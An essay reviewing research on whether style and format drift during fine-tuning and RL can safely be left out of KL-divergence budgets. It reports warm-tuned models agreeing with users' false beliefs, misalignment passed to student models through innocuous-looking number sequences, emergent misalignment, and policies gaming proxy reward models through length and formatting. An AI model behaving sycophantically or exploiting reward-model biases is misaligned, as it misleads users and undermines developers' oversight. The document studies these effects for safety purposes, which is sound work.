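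The damage extended to facts the base model had reliably known. Gekhman and colleagues trained a model only on questions whose answers it didn't know. When they stopped early, the model answered 95.6 percent of questions about the reliably known facts correctly, but when they continued until it had learned all the new answers, it answered 55.8 percent correctly. All the training sets used the same question-and-answer format, so format can't explain the loss.

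Gekhman and colleagues' findings partly support both sides. They conclude that fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to use the knowledge it already has, in line with the superficial alignment hypothesis. But they also show that a training stage that is inefficient at teaching facts can still make many answers wrong. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites earlier evidence of a possible mechanism, in which newly learned names become more probable even in unrelated contexts. A count of top-ranked tokens would miss these increases unless they changed which token ranked first.

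In *The Imitation Game* (2026), supervised fine-tuning on raw problems from a programming contest site lowered Qwen3-4B's average score by 16.5 points on general reasoning and 21.6 points on maths. Fine-tuning on the problems rewritten as everyday situations with worked reasoning produced gains instead, so the result depended heavily on how the examples were written.

### Reasoning models

Much recent post-training teaches models to write long chains of reasoning before they answer. In *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied a version of Lin and colleagues' method to one such model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. For each token in the model's responses, they checked whether a smaller model would have chosen the same one.

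Disagreement between an ordinary instruction-tuned model and its base model fell as the response went on, as Lin and colleagues had found. Disagreement between the reasoning model and either of those smaller models fell to about 20 percent of positions, then rose again and stayed at around 30 percent. The reasoning model had 32 billion parameters and the others 1.5 billion, so size could have caused the difference. But a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model trained on similar data disagreed with the large one much less from the start, which suggests that training matters more than size.

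Most of the disagreements were on words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively", usually near the start of a sentence. Li and colleagues describe these words as stylistic, and by word type they are. However, "wait" often introduces a check of the previous step, and the check can change the answer. Li and colleagues used the position of the disagreements to save computation by having the large model begin sentences and a small model finish them. The combination kept 86 to 100 percent of the large model's performance on four sets of difficult questions. A few words at the start of a sentence can evidently affect much of the reasoning, so divergence on them can't be assumed to be format drift.

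Safety training doesn't always concentrate divergence at the start of a response either. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains models to reason about whether a request is safe. On safety prompts, divergence from the base model stayed high throughout the response, while on general prompts it stayed low. Exempting the opening tokens as format would therefore exclude much of the change from the safety training that Qi and colleagues studied, but much less of the change from this method.

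### The missing measurement

A brief search of the literature found no published KL divergence in nats between a base model and its SFT model, divided by type of token. The closest measurements each lack something:

- Lin and colleagues and Chen and colleagues plot KL by position in the response, without dividing it by type of token.
- *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) compares fine-tuned versions of LLaMA-3-8B with the pretrained model, but only on the first token, and only over the ten tokens that the fine-tuned model scores highest.
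- *Features as Rewards* (2026) divides KL between names and other details that are factually supported and those that are not, which is close to a measure of content. But it compares models before and after training against a reward, not before and after supervised fine-tuning.

By the data processing inequality, the change in benchmark accuracy sets a rough lower limit on K(C), the divergence in content alone. This estimate treats the accuracies as probabilities and assumes that the graders judged content and not layout. From the base to the chat version, Llama-2-7B's accuracy rises from 3.7 to 23.0 percent on GSM8K, which implies at least 0.25 nats. Its rise from 34 to 68 percent on TruthfulQA implies at least 0.24 nats on those prompts.

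These minimums are small compared with the tens of nats that format changes could plausibly add, so format may well account for most of the total. But the minimums come from the coarsest possible description of content, and the actual figures could be many times higher. Even 0.25 nats can double the rate of true answers on TruthfulQA, and it could also allow an equally large change for the worse.

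## Whether training on style changes content

To test whether training on style changes content, a researcher needs two sets of example responses that assert the same things in different styles. The researcher fine-tunes a copy of the same model on each set, then asks both copies questions with checkable answers. If one copy gets more of them wrong, training on its style has changed content, and leaving that drift out of a KL budget would hide the change. Few experiments isolate style this well. The closest had a model rewrite the responses with instructions to change only their tone, though the rewriting may have changed more than that. Another changed vocabulary, and a third used training data that contained no sentences.

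### A warmer tone

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, started with 3,667 ChatGPT responses from 1,617 real conversations with people. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite each response in a warmer tone without changing its meaning or facts. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-2.5-32B and GPT-4o on the rewritten conversations. The models' writing became much warmer over the first two passes through the data and little warmer after that, so they tested the models from the end of the second pass.

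The test questions covered general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. On the unmodified questions, the original models' error rates ranged from 4 to 35 percent across tasks. Warmth training raised error rates by 8.6 percentage points in medicine, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average rise was 7.43 points after adjusting for differences between tasks and models. Errors rose by an average of about 60 percent relative to each task's original error rate. The paper's abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, which presumably describes the harder conditions below.

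The accuracy gap between the warm and original models widened when Ibrahim and colleagues added personal remarks to the questions. It was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, but only 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the model. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the gap was 11 points, so the warm models were more sycophantic as well as less accurate. In one example, a user who is feeling down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm model sympathizes and agrees.

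A change of this size is hard to see in a KL total. If a model gets 20 percent of questions wrong and that rises by 7.43 points, K(C), the divergence in content alone, could be as low as 0.016 nats. The accompanying change in tone could easily be hundreds of times larger. If the developer had exempted tone by simply subtracting the divergence in format, the rule would have exempted the errors too.

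### Whether the tone caused the errors

Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether warmth training had damaged the models in ways unrelated to style. The warm models did about as well as the originals on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused harmful requests at similar rates. Their answers were shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877, but adjusting for length reduced the rise in errors only from 7.43 to 6.99 points. These results suggest that warmth training changed how the models answered open questions and left most of their knowledge intact. A developer who relied on MMLU, GSM8K and a refusal test would therefore have approved nearly all of the warm models.

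In the most informative check, Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations, but with the responses rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Across the test conditions, these cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. The cold models made significantly fewer errors than the warm models in 79 percent of comparisons. Training a model on a new style therefore doesn't inevitably make it less accurate, and can even make it more accurate.

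An earlier version of the study, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher's *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), explains that GPT-4o produced the cold responses by removing the warmth from the warm ones. If adding the warmth had introduced factual mistakes, most of them should have remained in the cold responses, yet the models trained on those responses stayed accurate. Factual mistakes in the training data therefore probably don't explain why the warm models were less accurate.

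The rewriting may have changed more than style. The instructions for the warm version required GPT-4o to preserve all factual details, avoid greetings and emojis, add no new bullet points and keep to about the same length. They also required it to validate the user's feelings and provide "sincere reassurance and encouragement". Reassurance can be a claim about the world, as when a doctor tells a patient that a lump is nothing to worry about, and a model trained to validate feelings may also learn to validate beliefs. The instructions for the cold version removed reassurance and validation along with the warm tone, so comparing the two versions can't separate the effect of tone from the effect of reassurance and validation.

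Ibrahim and colleagues compared 50 of the warm responses with the originals to check that the meaning had not changed. Even if all 50 were faithful, as many as 6 percent of the full set, or more than 200 responses, could still have changed in meaning. The GPT-4o control is also slightly mismatched, because they had to train the cold version at a lower learning rate (which sets how much each step changes the weights) to keep it stable.

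They hypothesize that warmth and accommodation go together in the human writing that models learn from, because people who want to preserve a relationship soften hard truths and avoid contradiction. A model trained to write like a close friend would then also agree like one, even if no training example contained a false statement. In support of this, they found that instructing three of the models to be warm, without fine-tuning, had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect. The link between warmth and error must therefore already have existed in the models. But the instructions also asked for validation and reassurance, so the test doesn't show how much of the effect comes from tone alone.

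Which explanation is right matters little for a KL budget, because developers who set out to make a model friendlier will probably ask for reassurance as well and would describe the result as a change of tone. The main limit on applying the study to supervised fine-tuning in general is that all five models had already learned to answer in dialogue format. The experiment measured the effect of changing a chat model's tone, and turning a base model into an SFT model is a much larger and more varied change.

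### Outdated bird names

Vocabulary is a borderline case of style. Choosing between two names for the same bird can affect more than wording. An outdated name also indicates when a text was written, and a reader who looks it up today may not find the bird.

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to requests to name a bird. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes the data as 208 American bird names from John James Audubon's *Birds of America*, all now out of use. After this training, GPT-4.1 took on a 19th-century persona that extended well beyond birds. This changed the content of its answers to other questions, since someone speaking from the 19th century will assert different things about medicine or politics from someone speaking today.

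Bayes' rule explains how such a narrow cue could have such a wide effect. Suppose that one in 1,000 texts that name a bird has a 19th-century author, that these authors use a now-outdated name half the time, and that modern authors use one only once in 10,000 times. A single outdated name then raises the probability that the author is from the 19th century from 0.1 percent to about 83 percent. If fine-tuning works by conditioning the base model on a kind of text, training on such names should move the model towards 19th-century writing as a whole, including its opinions. The conditioning argument is therefore less reassuring than it seemed, because fine-tuning can select a narrower kind of text than the developer intended.

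The effect varies a good deal between models. Betley and colleagues found it much weaker in open-weight models. When Clarke and colleagues trained two small open models on the outdated names alone, at most 10 percent of answers showed the persona, compared with at most 4.9 percent after training only on names still in use. The outdated names had some effect, but they fell far short of changing the models' voice completely. The effect of dialogue training should depend on which authors the model associates with the style. A polite assistant's style was rare in text written before chatbots, and it is hard to say which opinions and habits a base model associates with it.

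### Number sequences

Spillover can also occur when the training data has no recognizable style. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) instructed a "teacher" model to prefer a particular animal, then had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that wasn't a correctly formatted list of numbers and fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the rest. When the teacher preferred owls, the share of students' answers that named the owl as favourite animal rose from 12 percent to more than 60 percent. The researchers call this effect *subliminal learning*.

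The controls make it unlikely that the format caused the shift. Students trained on numbers from an uninstructed teacher showed no such shift, and neither did students whose teachers preferred other animals. Putting the same sequences in a model's prompt, without fine-tuning, also had no effect, so the preference did not come from anything the model could readily pick up by reading the numbers.

More worrying traits passed to students in the same way. Cloud and colleagues used a version of GPT-4.1 whose training on insecure code had made it misaligned, meaning here that it often gave hostile or harmful answers to innocent questions. They removed 34 numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, from its output. Students trained on the rest gave misaligned answers to neutral questions about 10 percent of the time, roughly ten times the control rate. In another test, the teacher wrote out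 its reasoning on school maths problems, and they filtered out wrong answers and any sign of misalignment. About 8 percent of those students' answers were misaligned, compared with under 1 percent for the controls.

Trait transmission depended on the teacher and student starting from the same or closely matched weights. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed traits to each other, probably because they share a starting point, while students from other model families were unaffected. Even within the Qwen and Gemma families, preferences for some animals did not transfer, for unknown reasons.

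Cloud and colleagues also prove a theorem that explains why a shared starting point matters. The argument is short if the student minimizes the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's:

1. The teacher takes a small training step Δ from the shared starting weights. The step lowers some loss, for instance one that measures how far the model is from preferring owls.
2. On any prompt, the teacher's outputs change by approximately JΔ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights.
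3. The student starts from the same weights and trains to match the teacher's outputs on that prompt. Its first step is proportional to JᵀJΔ.
4. The inner product of the student's step with Δ is then proportional to ‖JΔ‖², the squared size of the change in the teacher's outputs, which is never negative.
5. The teacher moved in the direction that lowers its loss fastest. A small step with a positive inner product with Δ therefore lowers that loss too.

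The prompt doesn't have to mention owls. The only exception is a prompt on which the teacher's step left its outputs unchanged, because the student then has nothing to imitate. If the student starts from different weights, its matrix of derivatives is different and step 4 no longer follows.

The theorem covers only one small step and gives the direction of the student's movement but not its size, so the effect could be too small to notice. Together with the experiments, though, it casts doubt on exempting format drift because a developer has read the demonstrations and found that they teach only layout and tone. Cloud and colleagues' number sequences transmitted traits even though a reader would have found nothing objectionable in them. The risk is greatest when developers fine-tune a model on responses from another version of the same model, as many now do. Current evidence suggests that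 demonstrations written by people or by an unrelated model do not transmit traits in this way, although they can transmit others that a reader may be able to see.

### The dispute over LoRA

Many researchers fine-tune open models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to each weight matrix. The correction's *rank* determines how complex it can be. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the animal experiments on Qwen2.5-7B with ranks from 1 to 512. For the animals that showed an effect, it was weak at very low and high ranks and strongest in between. A preference for cats passed on best at rank 8 and a preference for eagles at rank 64, while a preference for dolphins did not pass on at any rank. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights without LoRA.

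The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Qwen's default prompt gives the model's name and maker. In the wolf experiment, students trained at rank 32 with this prompt mentioned a wolf in 50.4 percent of answers when tested with the same prompt, against 8.9 percent for the original model. When tested without a system prompt, the students mentioned one in 12.9 percent. Nief and colleagues then switched the correction on only while the model processed the word "Qwen" in the prompt. This recovered most of the effect for cats and eagles, while switching it on everywhere except at that word removed nearly all of the effect.

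These results show that subliminal learning in open models is fragile, but calling it an "artifact" may be too strong. Cloud and colleagues' most striking results come from GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, which they trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Nief and colleagues say OpenAI gives no details of that procedure, and they studied only open models. Ibrahim and colleagues describe the same service as training all of a model's weights. If they are right, the effect occurred in OpenAI's models without LoRA. The theorem doesn't assume LoRA either, and Cloud and colleagues saw a similar effect in a small image classifier.

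Even if the spillover required LoRA, the finding would matter to the many developers who use it. By trying more LoRA ranks, Nief and colleagues also found stronger effects in some open models than Cloud and colleagues had. Because the spillover depends on the system prompt, a developer who tests a fine-tuned model under a different prompt from the one used in training could miss it entirely.

The doubt about LoRA applies less to the warmth study. Ibrahim and colleagues trained their four open models with LoRA at rank 8, but GPT-4o, which they trained through OpenAI's service, also became less accurate. Instructing models to be warm, without any training, had a similar effect, which a fault in the training method can't explain.

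### Ordinary training data

The experiments on warmth, bird names and numbers all used data that researchers had designed or chosen to reveal a particular effect. They show that spillover can happen, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often it happens in ordinary dialogue training. Researchers tend to test styles they expect to affect content, such as friendliness, and few would publish a study in which training on a punctuation habit changed nothing.

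Fine-tuning on ordinary data, including lists and maths questions, has weakened models' refusals of harmful requests. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that such fine-tuning reduced general ability much less. The warm models, by contrast, still refused harmful requests but became less accurate. Their refusals may have held up partly because the warmth data deliberately included examples of refusals. A developer testing for spillover therefore can't assume that results for one kind of content apply to the rest.

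*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that GPT-4o became mildly incoherent and misaligned after 5 to 10 steps of supervised fine-tuning on benign human data. So few steps would normally change a model only slightly, so this is some evidence that training on benign data can affect more than style. However, the model may have given bad answers because it was incoherent, not because it learned a harmful trait along with the style. GPT-4o was also already tuned and had to learn a new way of writing, and a base model learning dialogue for the first time may behave differently.

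Other evidence suggests that spillover is often absent or avoidable. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) examined *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on one narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave much more widely. Only 2 of the 12 open models tested showed this consistently. Models usually learned the narrow task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90 percent of task performance. For closed models, where users can't inspect intermediate versions, a lower learning rate removed 76.5 percent of the misalignment and kept 97.7 percent of the performance.

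Those models were trained on bad examples, so the low rate of spillover is encouraging for training on harmless changes of style. But misalignment was more severe in larger models (a correlation of 0.67), and the two consistent cases both had more than 200 billion parameters. Results from small open models may therefore understate the risk in the large models most people use. A subtler kind of spillover can also be much more regular. In the warmth study, accuracy fell in all five models, including the one with 8 billion parameters.

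None of this shows how often training on style changes content in the step that matters most to the debate over KL budgets, from a base model to its SFT model. To estimate that rate, researchers would have to fine-tune the same base model on several versions of ordinary demonstrations that differ only in style, then compare the resulting models on a wide range of questions. The cold models come closest to an encouraging result from such a test, but they also started from chat models.

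### Whether the size of the divergence predicts spillover

If spillover grew steadily with KL divergence, developers could use total drift as a fair measure of the risk, without separating format from content. The closest evidence concerns *forgetting*, the loss of old skills during training on a new task. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, science questions or using software tools, with either supervised fine-tuning or RL without a KL penalty. They measured forgetting on six unrelated tests, including TruthfulQA and MMLU. At the same performance on the new task, RL preserved old skills much better than supervised fine-tuning did.

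The KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models on the new task's prompts predicted forgetting. In the language models, a quadratic function of this divergence explained 71 percent of the variation in forgetting, regardless of training method.

Shenfeld and colleagues also built a small image classifier to examine the relationship more closely. The classifier had to say whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. Any digit of the right kind counted as correct, so an image of a 4 could be labelled 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. Choosing among those labels is a little like choosing among formats for the same answer, because the choice doesn't affect whether the answer is right. Supervised training on an arbitrary choice of correct labels made the classifier forget more about an unrelated task, recognizing clothes, than RL did. When they instead chose the correct labels that required the least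 divergence from the original classifier, supervised training caused less forgetting than RL. In this setting, KL divergence explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting.

This result is perhaps the best experimental evidence for counting drift that looks irrelevant to the reward. The arbitrary labels were as correct as the others, yet learning them damaged an unrelated skill. But the classifier was a three-layer network, and digit labels are only loosely comparable to tone or layout. A large language model may have more capacity to learn a new format without damaging its other skills.

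The relationship between KL divergence and forgetting is also less settled in language models than those figures suggest. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and the loss of performance on other tasks across all its models, methods and datasets, so a linear fit explains 27 percent of the variation. A larger divergence did not always bring more forgetting, though the paper estimated KL from only 100 examples, which may have added noise.

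Both studies measured KL(π_ref ‖ π), with the original model as the reference, which is the reverse of the divergence that a KL budget limits. This direction is much more sensitive to lost behaviour than to new behaviour. If a harmful response rises from one in a million samples to one in five, KL(π ‖ π_ref) is 2.26 nats, but KL(π_ref ‖ π) is only 0.22. It makes sense that KL(π_ref ‖ π) predicts forgetting, which is a loss of behaviour, but this evidence may not carry over to new behaviour, such as a habit of agreeing with false beliefs.

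The experiments on style give some reason to doubt that measuring only the size of a change is enough. Warm and cold training both changed a model's tone throughout its responses, but only the warm models became consistently less accurate. Unless the cold models moved a much shorter distance, the direction of the change mattered more than its size. Number sequences from a teacher that prefers owls look like those from an uninstructed teacher and teach the same format. A student probably has to move about as far to imitate either teacher, but it picks up a preference for owls only from the one that has it.

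Divergence measured on the training prompts can also miss a change that appears on other prompts. If a student used to name the owl in 12 percent of its answers to a question and now does so in 60 percent, its divergence from the original model on that question is at least 0.65 nats. A developer who computes KL only on requests for numbers would miss this. Measuring KL over a wide range of prompts would help if they include the questions on which the model has changed.

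## Whether reward models err on style

During RL or best-of-n, exempting format drift from the KL budget is safe only if the proxy reward model's error does not depend on format. If the reward model overvalues length, a policy that earns extra reward by writing longer answers is already overoptimizing, and a budget that excludes changes in length doesn't limit that error.

Researchers can measure quite precisely how much a proxy reward model adds to a response's score for a feature such as a list, by editing responses and scoring them again. The list's value to users is much harder to measure, and only the difference between that value and the added score is error.

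### Scores when only the format changes

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) paired responses that contained a pattern, such as bold text, with copies that had only the pattern removed. Using 200 pairs per pattern, they counted how often various reward models and automated judges preferred the version with the pattern. A model with no bias toward or against the pattern would choose that version half the time.

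| Model | Bold | Lists | Emojis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo as judge | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% |

All five reward models favoured bold text, but they disagreed about emojis. OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX retrained to remove several biases other than its preference for lists, which became stronger.

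Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, measured how much reward formatting brings, which win rates don't show. In 18,537 responses from policies that had already gone through RL, deleting headers and bold text lowered the proxy reward by 0.17 standard deviations, and deleting list markers lowered it by 0.03. Deleting all three together lowered it by 0.49, more than twice the sum of the separate drops. The proxy evidently gives most of the reward for layout as long as either kind of formatting remains, so a test that removes one feature at a time can miss much of the effect.

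A reward model can learn to prefer lists from very little data. Zhang and colleagues trained one on comparisons from which they had removed all lists, and it preferred lists 51 percent of the time. They then added pairs in which the version with a list always won. These pairs made up 0.7 percent of the data and raised the figure to 77.5 percent.

Reward models can also exaggerate a weak tendency in their labels. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studied three sets of comparisons: general questions (WebGPT), technical questions (Stack) and conversation (RLCD). In WebGPT, annotators preferred the longer answer only 55.7 percent of the time, yet the reward model's scores for responses to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.72 with length. When the reward models confidently disagreed with the labels, they nearly always favoured the longer response. These disagreements are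 errors by the annotators' own standard, whether or not readers value length.

### Newer reward models and the opposite mistake

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, four of them at or near the top of a recent ranking. For each school maths problem in a set, they wrote a correct answer, a padded version of it nearly three times as long, and an incorrect answer of ordinary length. They checked how often each reward model preferred each correct version to the incorrect one. The oldest model did better when the correct answer was padded. Several of the newer ones, trained on data curated to remove the preference for length, did worse, sometimes choosing a concise wrong answer over a padded correct one.

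All five models also penalized hedging. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of the correct answer, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percent. The models preferred wrong answers stated directly to the same answers stated with doubt. A developer who exempted hedging as tone would let optimization remove expressions of doubt without using any of the budget.

Some reward model preferences involve styles that no list of headers, bullets and emojis would cover. Fein and colleagues measured how typical each response was of a particular language model's writing, compared with other models' writing. The absolute correlation with reward averaged only about 0.1, but it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models.

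### How much of the gain in RL is length

Singhal and colleagues also measured how much the reward gain from RL depends on a preference for length. They grouped responses from the SFT model and the PPO policy by similar length, then compared rewards within each group. The gain within groups, which a change in length can't explain, made up 2 percent of the total gain in reward on WebGPT, 27 percent on RLCD and 53 percent on Stack, where the SFT model's answers were already close to the length limit.

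Singhal and colleagues then discarded the reward model and rewarded the policy only for approaching a target length. Simulated annotators, built from OpenAI's models, preferred these length-only policies to the SFT model about as often as they preferred policies trained on the learned reward. The rates were 56 and 58 percent respectively on WebGPT, 64 and 63 on RLCD, and 59 and 58 on Stack. The researchers warn that the simulated annotators may themselves favour length.

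The length-only reward comes close to testing what a KL penalty does when the reward measures only format. Removing the penalty raised the average response length on RLCD from 98 to 163 tokens and lowered the policy's win rate against the SFT model from 64 to 51 percent. The win rate fell less on WebGPT, and almost nothing changed on Stack. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty kept the policy from adding length through repetition. But they removed the whole penalty, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if only length were exempt.

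A stronger KL penalty did not reliably curb response length when the policy trained on the learned reward. Tripling the penalty cut the average WebGPT response from 230 tokens to 120, close to the SFT model's 100, but also removed most of the reward gain. On the other two datasets, responses stayed about as long as before. Length still explained most of the remaining reward gain on WebGPT and RLCD. Counting format drift against the KL budget can therefore limit this kind of error, but it doesn't make the policy produce better content.

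Format drift in RL might also be a side effect of training that has little to do with the reward. Wang and colleagues provide evidence against this. Their forecast follows from the formula for the ideal penalized policy. If a developer changes the reward by a small amount Δr, the formula multiplies each response's probability by roughly 1 + Δr/β and rescales. The average of any feature f, such as the number of headers, then changes by about

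Cov(f, Δr)/β,

where the covariance is taken over responses to the same prompt.

In one experiment, researchers trained reward models that valued headers, list markers and two other features more or less than the original did, then compared each resulting policy with one trained on an unedited copy of the original. They excluded two of the eight conditions, in which responses grew until many hit the length limit. In the other six, the covariance correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes for which it gave a consistent sign. It also explained 82 percent of the change in headers, list markers and length after 200 steps, though the policies moved only about a fifth to a quarter as far as the ideal formula implies. Format evidently follows the reward quite closely. However, the comparison cancels any drift that both policies share, so some of the total drift may be incidental.

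### Whether users want the format too

Lambert defends style as something people value. In his comparisons of models before and after preference training, the later answers present the same facts under headings and in numbered lists, which makes them easier to use. But he also calls length "Goodhart's favorite axis". His example of style going wrong is a special version of Meta's Llama 4 that came second on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models' answers. It wrote long, enthusiastic answers full of emojis. The model Meta released had a more ordinary tone and later ranked far lower.

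Votes alone can't show whether formatting improved an answer or voters were biased towards formatting. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) studied a French site of the same kind and found that models whose answers people preferred also used more formatting. The data fit two explanations, that formatting won votes by itself or that better models also organize their answers better.

Automated judges seem to overvalue style compared with people. In Zhang and colleagues' data, GPT-4 usually favored length, bold text and lists more strongly than human voters did. It also favored emojis and links, which people did not. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites a study by Dubois and colleagues in which correcting an automated benchmark for length raised its agreement with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. If people favored length as much as the judge did, the correction should have lowered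 agreement.

Sometimes more formatting comes with less error. Wang and colleagues replaced their proxy, trained on 3,000 comparisons, with reward models trained on 20,000 or 80,000. Policies trained against all three replacements used more formatting and wrote longer answers. Over the first 30 steps, the gold reward rose and the gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed, so a count of added headers would have wrongly suggested that error was growing.

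That result depends on the gold reward, which was the average of two models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. Fein and colleagues tested three models from the same series and found errors on length and hedging in all of them. The better proxies may therefore have matched the gold reward partly because they had the same stylistic biases.

Wang and colleagues also found that, late in training, the gap grew most in the policies that had moved furthest in KL divergence, and that the five features they tracked did not account for this growth. This favours counting total KL divergence, because a measure limited to known formats would have missed the growth. However, they did the analysis after seeing the results, and in a later test the policies that moved further did not lose gold reward.

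### Reward models built to ignore style

If developers could remove style errors from the reward model, the objection to an exemption would be much weaker. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model with two outputs, one meant to capture quality and the other format. The training discouraged correlation between the quality score and the amount of bold text or the number of lists, so that developers could drop the format score. Preference for bold fell from 89.0 to 50.5 percent and for lists from 92.5 to 53.0 percent, with little or no loss of accuracy on a standard benchmark. Deleting every comparison that contained either pattern also removed the bias, but it discarded 57 percent of the data and made the reward model less accurate.

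Other methods adjust a reward model after training. *SteerRM* (2026) suppresses internal features associated with format. Across six reward models, this raised accuracy by 3.4 to 10.3 points on the hardest part of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the richer formatting. The improvement seems likely to carry over to policies, since *RM-Bench* (2024) reports that reward models with higher accuracy on those pairs produced PPO policies with less style bias. Fein and colleagues remove a single direction from the reward model's internal representation. This reduced the errors on length and hedging, but they consider the preference for particular models' writing too entangled with other signals for such a simple correction.

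These methods strengthen the case for exempting a format that a developer has tested, such as bold text, but not for exempting format in general. The preference for lists in OffsetBias and the penalty for padding in newer models both appeared in reward models that developers had tried to debias. A policy under optimization can also move towards whichever format the correction didn't cover.

### Rewards checked by a program

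A program that compares a final answer with the correct one gives no extra reward for long or confident prose. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), models trained with such a checker averaged about 440 tokens on open-ended prompts, down from 668 before training. Models trained on chat prompts against a reward model averaged 729. Correcting for length and layout lowered the win rates of the models trained on open-ended prompts by 2.4 to 2.9 points but left the ranking unchanged, so their gains did not come only from style.

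A checker can still reward format, because it has to find the answer in a response before it can check it. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on maths problems and graded it with a strict score, which required both a correct answer and the prescribed wrapper, and a lenient score, which ignored the wrapper. Early in training, the strict score rose from 5.0 to 17.5 percent and use of the wrapper rose from 9.2 to 53.3 percent. The lenient score changed much less, so the model had mostly learned to present answers it could already find. After 2,000 more steps, the lenient score had risen from 30.0 to 40.8 percent, and the wrapper appeared in 98.3 percent of responses.

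By the data processing inequality, raising use of the wrapper from 9.2 to 98.3 percent requires a KL divergence of at least 2.3 nats, while the rise in the lenient score requires only 0.03. The wrapper is perhaps the best case for an exemption during RL, because a program can recognize it exactly, the software needs it, and adding more of it once it is present earns no more reward. Length and enthusiasm have no natural point at which adding more stops earning reward.

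Developers sometimes reward layout or length directly. The reward in *WideSeek-R1* (2026) includes a bonus for valid Markdown and a penalty for excessive length, and is zero if the format is invalid. *How2Everything* (2026) trained models to write step-by-step instructions and rewarded them for staying close to a reference length. In preliminary runs without that reward, the 8-billion-parameter model's average output grew from 97 to 149 tokens and its benchmark score rose from 48.6 to 67.0. The paper attributes the higher score to verbosity, not better instructions.

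### What the SFT model gives the reward model to judge

Supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations determines how often lists appear before optimization starts, even though it doesn't search for proxy reward. Suppose again that a proxy adds two points for lists that users don't care about. If the SFT model uses lists in half its responses, optimization can make them universal with a KL divergence of 0.69 nats, raising the mean error by 1 point. If the SFT model already uses them 99 percent of the time, making them universal adds only 0.02 points. If it uses them 1 percent of the time, the same change adds nearly 2 points but requires 4.6 nats.

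A uniform format can protect against a known format bias, because it leaves the reward model few differences in format to reward. But the reward model may still judge content poorly in that format. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested five reward models on moral comparisons and found accuracies between 42 and 59 percent. Accuracy rose to between 69 and 79 percent when the same items were put in another template. That template also added an instruction explaining the task, so the increase may not be due to layout alone.

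Evidence from RL suggests that reward models work better when they match the policy. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), most reward models with reasonable benchmark scores produced similarly good PPO policies, but results dropped significantly when the reward model and policy started from different models or were trained on different ranges of prompts. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that reward models tended to cause reward hacking if they were accurate on other models' responses but inaccurate on the policy's own. A developer who changes the SFT model's format should therefore remeasure the reward model's accuracy on the new responses, even if the format change itself did no harm.

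A search found no experiment that optimized the same proxy reward from reference policies differing only in format and compared how true utility changed during optimization. Gao and colleagues compared SFT models of different sizes, and Wolf and colleagues compared starting points with different histories of optimization. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* repeated its experiments after fine-tuning on a different dataset and found similar results, but the datasets differed in content as well as format.

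Researchers could test whether a KL budget transfers between formats by fine-tuning one base model on two versions of the same demonstrations, one with lists and one in prose. They would need a proxy reward model trained equally on both formats, and human judges or another measure of true utility that doesn't share the proxy's biases. They would also need to check that the two SFT models gave equally good answers before optimizing them against the proxy. If true utility then peaked at different KL distances from the two SFT models, a budget calibrated on one format would not be safe to reuse for the other.

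## Ways of keeping the account

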